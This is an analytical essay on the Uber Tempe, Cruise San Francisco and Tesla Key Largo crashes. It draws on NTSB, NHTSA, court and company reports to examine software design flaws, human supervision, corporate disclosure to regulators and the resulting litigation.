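On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 struck her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, software that did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped beforehand. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

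The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The system recorded no sensor failure during the trip, and it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave unknown objects, labelled "other", no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing if it tracked someone steadily and kept the label "pedestrian".

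It never gave Herzberg that label. From the car's data, investigators reconstructed what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
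| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to detect that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted the wrong direction, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to follow the lane. Herzberg was walking at a steady pace with a bicycle and did not closely resemble either a pedestrian or a cyclist, so her earlier positions were the most useful evidence the car had. There may have been some reason to discard them, since a new label can mean that the sensors have picked up a different object.

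Uber knew that people crossed roads like this one away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and the company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated it. The software's list of goals did not include crossing away from a crosswalk, so the company depended on the operator to deal with it.

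### A one-second delay and a disabled brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then did nothing for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began.

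Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The worry was reasonable, because Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. After the one-second delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so within its limits could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, even though hitting someone at a lower speed is much less likely to kill them.

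The delay gets most of the attention in accounts of the crash, but removing it alone would have achieved little. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Had the car started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would have lost roughly

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or 8 mph, and struck Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20. With that change and no delay, but with the system's braking still capped at 7 metres per second squared, the speed at impact would have been about 27 mph. To avoid her completely, the car needed to use the four seconds that the software had spent relabelling her.

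The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but in the 17 simulations where it missed her, slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

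Volvo had an obvious interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a physical test supports it. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had also overcome the technical obstacles by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its own radars to another frequency, settled which system took priority, and left Volvo's braking on.

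### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

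The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The dashcam footage, in which Herzberg appears from darkness about two seconds before impact, understates how far a driver could see. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

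Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely and harder to notice. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. An inward-facing camera filmed every operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Its Tempe workforce numbered 254 at the time of the crash, though some of the 18 may have worked elsewhere. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of the operator in the Herzberg crash, who had driven the route 73 times and received a performance award a few months earlier.

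Research on automation complacency had shown that people become less attentive when they supervise a system that usually works, so the safety driver's behaviour was foreseeable in general terms. That does not excuse watching television, which Uber had forbidden. But a company that relies on a person as its last safeguard needs to check that the person is watching the road, and Uber already had the cameras to do so.

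The NTSB traced these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture, which it describes as the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety. Uber's driverless division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no overall safety plan and no manager responsible solely for risk. The head of operations also managed risk, without experience of safety management. Company policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. The operator never took one, even after Herzberg's death, although a police expert saw no sign that she was impaired.

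An auditor could have found all of this before anyone died. That partly answers the complaint that investigators discover a bad culture only after an accident. The finding is weaker evidence of how Uber compared with its rivals, because the investigators examined only Uber.

### Probable cause and the prosecution

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed first were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's safety culture. It then listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, as long as a person was in the car.

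This order lists first the person with the least power over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's bodywork absorbs an impact. Uber's managers chose the delay, the single operator and the disabled brakes, while the operator controlled only where she looked. The board described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. If so, replacing her with another operator under the same conditions would have left much of the danger.

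The board's choice has some merit. The operator's whole job was to watch the road, and she could have prevented the death. She was streaming television, which most operators presumably did not do. The NTSB also says that it does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. To prevent further crashes, it made six recommendations, all to organisations: two to the federal vehicle regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle departments and one to Uber. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

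In March 2019 a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over Herzberg's death. The following year a grand jury indicted the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the death, and it sold its driverless division in 2020.

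### How the Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running many of its cars without operators by 2023. It had offered driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022. Staff in Arizona could connect to a car remotely, but nobody watched each car continuously.

Shortly before 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, one of these cars and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light on Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. Cruise later commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and a legal investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

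The woman first crossed the Cruise car's lane, which took 2.6 seconds. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By then, the paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the woman could meet, but it did not check for collisions between other road users.

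The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Nissan's driver later fled. One of the Cruise car's cameras recorded the impact, but the software soon lost track of her and then recognised her only intermittently. She came off the Nissan and into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second collision, about 21 feet ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. Half a second later, the car sent its first command to brake because it had detected something in the road, but it had barely slowed when it hit her. The left front wheel ran over her.

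Exponent found that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph takes about 13 feet of hard braking, which left only about a third of a second to react. People usually need a second or more, so a human driver who waited until then would also have hit her. However, a driver who saw a pedestrian struck a few feet away might well have braked at once, two seconds earlier, and Exponent acknowledged that some would have. Carrier Management (2024) reported Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. That is fair if it refers to the woman's exact path through the air, but it is a less convincing reason to keep driving at 18 mph beside a collision.

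### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision differently depending on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity, according to the recall filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In some cases the car stayed where it was, and in others it pulled over to clear the road, which the engineers called reaching a "minimal risk condition".

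The car's response therefore depended on how the software classified the collision. The software worked out the point of impact partly from where it had been tracking objects just beforehand, but that information was poor because the woman was low down and close to the car, where the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. It recorded an impact on the side of the car instead of the front, and a side impact called for pulling over. The car had nowhere useful to pull over to, but the software had misjudged the car's position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

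The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The dragging ended because a wheel spun against her leg. The software wrongly attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a faulty sensor and stopped the car. Without this error, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as a cause. The crash therefore resembles the Mars lander crash more than the Therac-25 accidents, because the parts worked as intended but the design was inadequate for the situation. Koopman points to ISO 21448, the standard that covers this kind of shortcoming.

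### Koopman's case for analysing what happens after a crash

Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical" and said that nobody could reasonably have been expected to plan for it. Koopman answers that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering. He treats driving just after a collision as a separate problem, with different demands on sensors and prediction. Objects may be touching the car or lying under it, where its sensors detect them poorly. People who have just been hit do not move like other pedestrians. A manoeuvre that is usually safe, such as pulling over, can become the most dangerous option.

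In safety engineering terms, this is a call for a separate hazard analysis of the car's behaviour after a crash. The analysis could have started from a much simpler hazard than the collision with the Nissan, the car moving while a person is underneath it, and worked back to the failures that could cause it. In Cruise's design, a single error about the point of impact was enough, and a fault tree would have shown it as a single point of failure.

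Koopman proposes that the car locate every nearby person, including anyone who might be under it, before it moves. If it cannot, it should wait for a remote operator. The wait would have been only moments in this case, because the staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. One of them later recalled seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

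After an impact on a city street with a 25 mph limit, staying stopped is less risky than driving on, because a stopped car there mostly holds up traffic. But a stationary car on a fast road can cause another crash. Cruise's cars had also repeatedly blocked city streets and obstructed firefighters, and the city had complained strongly. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

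Koopman goes further and argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. An attentive person in the car would almost certainly have prevented the dragging, though the safety driver in Tempe was not paying attention. Koopman acknowledges that his analysis is limited because he worked from documents that Cruise had paid for and partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best available light.

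In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. With the update, a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

### The video that was supposed to speak for itself

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood two to three car lengths long. At 3:45 am an engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved forward after stopping, and when someone asked whether the pedestrian had been under it, he replied "I believe so". Senior managers discussed the dragging at 6:00 am.

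That day Cruise held video meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its driverless cars. In each, an employee played or tried to play a 45-second recording that showed the dragging, but his internet connection kept faltering. The officials may not have seen the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the same recording without interruption that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

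Reporters got a different video, which ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Early news coverage had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting this. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his head of communications considered releasing the full video or amending the press statement that morning, but did neither. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA after one day and ten days also left out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

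In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, lawyers at Quinn Emanuel criticized the company for poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's employees had expected officials to understand from the video what had happened and to ask questions. The lawyers called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

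The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, which makes their chronology hard to dispute. Their view of Cruise's intentions deserves more caution because Cruise and GM were their clients, they did not interview any of the regulators, and they could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen. Some of the evidence also counts against the innocent explanation. According to the report, a paralegal with little oversight prepared the one-day notice to NHTSA, but Koopman points out that in messages quoted in the same report, a deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft that omitted the dragging.

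Luu offers a different defence, that Cruise behaved much as technology companies normally do and was probably more open than most. He may be right, which would help explain how so many people could know about the dragging without anyone insisting on telling the regulators. But it is a weak defence for a company whose product can kill people. Regulators rely on manufacturers to report what their machines have done, as they relied on AECL, and Cruise had nine camera views of the event.

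### The penalties and the end of the service

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA in September 2024. Two months later, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on bad internet connections.

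The commercial damage was far greater. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Ten other employees who had helped brief regulators also left. Cruise returned to public roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, said it would stop funding robotaxis and use the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason. But the crash did set Cruise back by more than a year, while its main rival, Waymo, kept growing.

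### A known weakness and an unexamined situation

Uber knew that its software was bad at handling people who crossed away from crosswalks, and it relied on the operator to brake for them. This plan failed because Uber removed the second person from the car and disabled the factory braking system, then did not check whether the remaining person was watching the road. Engineers could have seen the problem in the camera footage they already had, without a deeper analysis of pedestrians.

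Better supervision of that kind would not have helped Cruise, whose car had no operator. Its engineers had written different post-collision responses for different cases, but they had not worked through the case in which the software wrongly identified where the impact was and the victim was still under the car. Following the existing procedure more carefully would not have fixed that omission.

The two systems also differed in how much time they allowed for human judgment. Uber's software paused for a second so that a person could intervene, but only braking could help at that point and the person was looking at a phone. Cruise's software paused for only a twentieth of a second, although the car was already stationary and people who could have told it to stay put were seconds away.

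Arizona required almost nothing of Uber. The NTSB recommended that the state review each company's safety plans before allowing tests, and described California's rules as an example of a more safety-driven approach. But California had reviewed and licensed Cruise without catching the danger of a car pulling over with someone beneath it. California's DMV could at least suspend Cruise's permit, although Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death without having a permit to suspend.

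## Tesla's driver assistance and the Key Largo crash

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and holds a set speed or a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is more capable and also works on city streets. Both are Level 2 on the scale that engineers use, which means the software steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch for anything it misses and respond in time. Tesla's customers do much the same job as the operator Uber trained and paid to watch the road in its Tempe test car, but they do it without that training and buy the software themselves.

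### Why supervision degrades

Drivers who supervise a reliable system spend hours watching it work. Looking away for a few seconds almost never has consequences, so they do it more often, and the rare situations that require them to respond come without warning.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured this effect in their 1993 paper *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a computer flight simulation kept an aircraft on course and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it themselves. For one group the system's reliability stayed constant, and for the other it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The group with constant reliability caught only 33% of the faults the system missed, compared with 82% for the other group. The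 problem largely disappeared in a second experiment, in which volunteers only had to watch the gauges.

The laboratory volunteers were not in danger, and a driver has stronger reasons to pay attention. But a driver whose car has behaved consistently for months, and who has a phone within reach, faces both of the conditions that made the volunteers miss faults.

A driver who has looked away also needs time to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) prompted 26 people in a simulator to take over from the automation at 70 mph, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. None of the prompts signalled an emergency, so the slowest drivers may have seen no need to hurry. But a Level 2 driver may get no prompt, because the software can't warn about a hazard it hasn't detected.

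Better software can therefore make a car more dangerous for a while. In an invented example, a system makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and a wary driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. An update then reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80%. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. A large enough improvement would outweigh any loss of attention, but a maker can't work out the effect of an update by testing the software alone.

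### Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight. Autopilot was on. The last stretch, Card Sound Road, is a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, that ends at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side of the intersection.

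The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the fullest public account of what followed and separates the agreed facts from the disputed ones. Off the highway, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The car kept steering itself. He then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

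The car detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the end of the drivable surface, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no stated cause. McGee drove through the intersection and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee told officers at the scene that he had dropped his phone and looked down.

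At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet per second. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 180 feet, plus perhaps another 140 while the driver reacts, so an attentive driver could have stopped well before the intersection. The alert came with 1.65 seconds and only 150 feet left, too late to stop even if the driver had reacted instantly.

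In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said the car did not react to the objects it had detected because the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and was not connected to the brakes or steering. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were designed to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but the Tahoe was side-on and beyond the end of the road. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Neither disputed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as the car approached the intersection.

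### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with Autopilot

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and settled separately with McGee. They did not deny that he had driven badly, but argued that Tesla had made such driving likely and had done too little to stop it.

The car let McGee turn on Autopilot on a road for which Tesla said it was unsuitable. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond, and it contends that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

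The plaintiffs also criticized how Tesla monitored its drivers. The car measured force on the steering wheel as a sign that somebody was holding it. If the driver ignored repeated warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He had already received one on the final trip and was one chime away from another when he crashed. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

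In a 2016 video, parts of which were staged, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year human intervention would make the car less safe. McGee recalled nothing that tied his habits to this marketing. He said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. He also said he knew that it wasn't self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. He had probably watched online videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

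In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The low share is consistent with Tesla's claim that ordinary buyers understood the limits. But if the same share held across a million cars sold, about 70,000 buyers would have misunderstood them.

### Tesla's answer

Tesla argued that the driver alone caused the crash. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), it said the crash "was caused by a distracted driver" and had nothing to do with Autopilot. McGee was speeding and looking at the floor, with his foot on the accelerator, at an intersection he knew well. On dozens of earlier trips, the car had stopped there only because he braked. Drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign, and people used their phones at the wheel before Autopilot existed.

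Tesla's most persuasive argument was about braking. In its opening statement, it challenged the plaintiffs to name any 2019 car that would have stopped in those conditions, and Tesla says they never tried. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for things that pose no danger, and the vehicle behind may then run into it. Uber's engineers worried about the same thing with their test cars.

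Tesla's defense of where Autopilot could be used was less convincing. It pointed out that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted the feature to mapped roads. Tesla considered the Cadillac a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It added that its own system followed lane markings and was not built around maps. But the car on Card Sound Road was already applying a 45 mph limit because it was not on a highway. The system could evidently distinguish between types of road, but it used this ability to set the speed limit and not to decide whether Autosteer should be available.

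Tesla said that only four cars at the time used a camera to watch the driver, and that sensing hands on the wheel was the normal practice. It also stressed that McGee's hands were on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. That fact helps the plaintiffs at least as much as it helps Tesla, because it means the system registered him as supervising the car the whole time he was groping for his phone.

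Causation was the plaintiffs' weakest point. One of their experts, the engineer Mary Cummings, believed that McGee had grown complacent and trusted the car to cover for him. She accepted that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and that she had no study showing that the name confused people. NHTSA had reached a similar view of the name, also by judgment rather than experiment. Cummings thought a longer lockout after the strikeouts would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. Tesla called this speculation. It is a reasonable inference, since McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, but nobody can know what he would have done with his phone in a car he had to steer himself.

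### How $329 million became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which is where the total of $329 million comes from. Tesla owes only its share of the losses:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million,

of which $19.5 million goes to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. With the punitive damages, that makes about $243 million. Insurance Journal describes it as the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case where the driver who died had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot or to rely on the man supervising it, which made blaming the user a less complete answer.

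Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Much of the money depends on one question of arithmetic. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom measured the cap against the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million and leaves the award untouched. Tesla measures it against its own $42.57 million. According to Electrek (2026), the company also relies on a pre-trial agreement that it says limits the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. It argues further that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages at all. If the compensatory award stays as it is, the possible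 results are:

| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded them | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla would pay nothing if the court accepted its main argument, that the car was not defective and McGee was the sole cause.

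### The appeal

Business groups, a legal foundation and three states have filed briefs supporting Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with insurers and other trade groups, calls the verdict an "innovation tax". The groups argue that nobody would have found a 2019 car defective for having no driver assistance at all, yet Tesla added one safety feature and lost because it had not added three more. In their view, this teaches other manufacturers to leave the feature out. They also warn against hindsight, since equipment that is rare in one year can look obligatory to a jury six years later.

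The incentive it describes is real, but the comparison is incomplete because a car without Autopilot doesn't need to check that its driver is supervising Autopilot. The feature created the problem that the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to control. Hindsight is also a weaker defence where an accident investigator had recommended the missing safeguards before the car was built.

The case against the punitive damages is stronger. Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct close to a reckless disregard for human life, and in 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them over another Autopilot death, in *Tesla v. Banner*. The court reasoned that the technology was state of the art, that it met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* argues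 that punishing Tesla so heavily makes little sense when the jury put most of the blame on McGee. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap to the punitive damages.

The plaintiffs replied in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered the innovation argument by saying that liability gives companies a reason to develop safer products, according to Curley's (2026) summary in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal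 Crash Verdict*.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA investigated Autopilot for several years, without deciding who should pay for any particular crash. It found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while the system's ease of use and control over the car encouraged them to trust it. Crashes in which drivers reacted late or not at all had occurred with every version of the hardware. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, and updated their software remotely. The update made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

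The update did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. By the spring of 2024 NHTSA had opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had worked, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. It was also concerned that part of the remedy needed the owner's consent and that drivers could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among 2 million cars do not show that the update failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash and the count does not measure how many it prevented. The optional parts are a clearer weakness, because drivers like McGee, who restarted Autopilot after repeated strikeouts, are the least likely to accept a restriction they can decline.

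### When the cameras cannot see

FSD poses a different problem, because a driver who is willing to take over may not know that it is necessary. About three and a half years before the Key Largo crash, Musk had praised the radar in Tesla's cars for seeing through fog, rain, snow and dust. In mid-2021 the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. To compensate, it added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver.

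NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of this software in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, glare or something in the air such as dust had impaired the cameras, and the software either failed to detect this or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of the same kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

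This resembles the common-cause failures that invalidate a fault tree analysis. If the software judges visibility from the same cameras it uses to detect traffic, bad light can keep it from detecting both the car ahead and the loss of visibility. The driver is then the only independent safeguard, and the warning meant to alert the driver has failed too. In July, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

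Tesla has developed an update to the warning software, which by its own analysis might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes but probably not in the other six. In its July letter, the agency also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", because it considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The investigation has not established a defect.

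Nine crashes is a small number for 3.2 million vehicles. Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles the cars drove with FSD on, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly figures. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

### What Tesla redacts

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving under a standing order. The agency publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold confidential business information. In the published reports on its driver-assistance crashes, Tesla has withheld the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was being used in the conditions the system was designed for. The reports still show details such as the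 date, the city, the speed and the severity of any injury.

Outsiders would need the missing items to repeat the arguments about Key Largo for another crash. They need the narrative to tell whether the car missed an obstacle or the driver overrode the system, and the version number to check whether crashes became rarer after an update. Tesla may have a legitimate interest in keeping its rivals from learning how each version performs, and NHTSA can see the full reports, but the public has to take the agency's word, or Tesla's, for what they contain.

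Reports can also arrive late. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until 27 June 2024. Tesla started work on the update to the warning software the next day.

### Findings in Tesla's favour

A Tesla crash isn't necessarily caused by software. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). This is evidence against the claim that the software drove the car into the victim by itself. It doesn't settle whether Tesla shares the blame, because McGee had also overridden his cruise control and a jury still found Tesla partly responsible. NHTSA was also investigating the July case. It is still unconfirmed whether Tesla's software was involved in an October 2026 crash in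 Fairfield, so that crash isn't yet evidence for either side.

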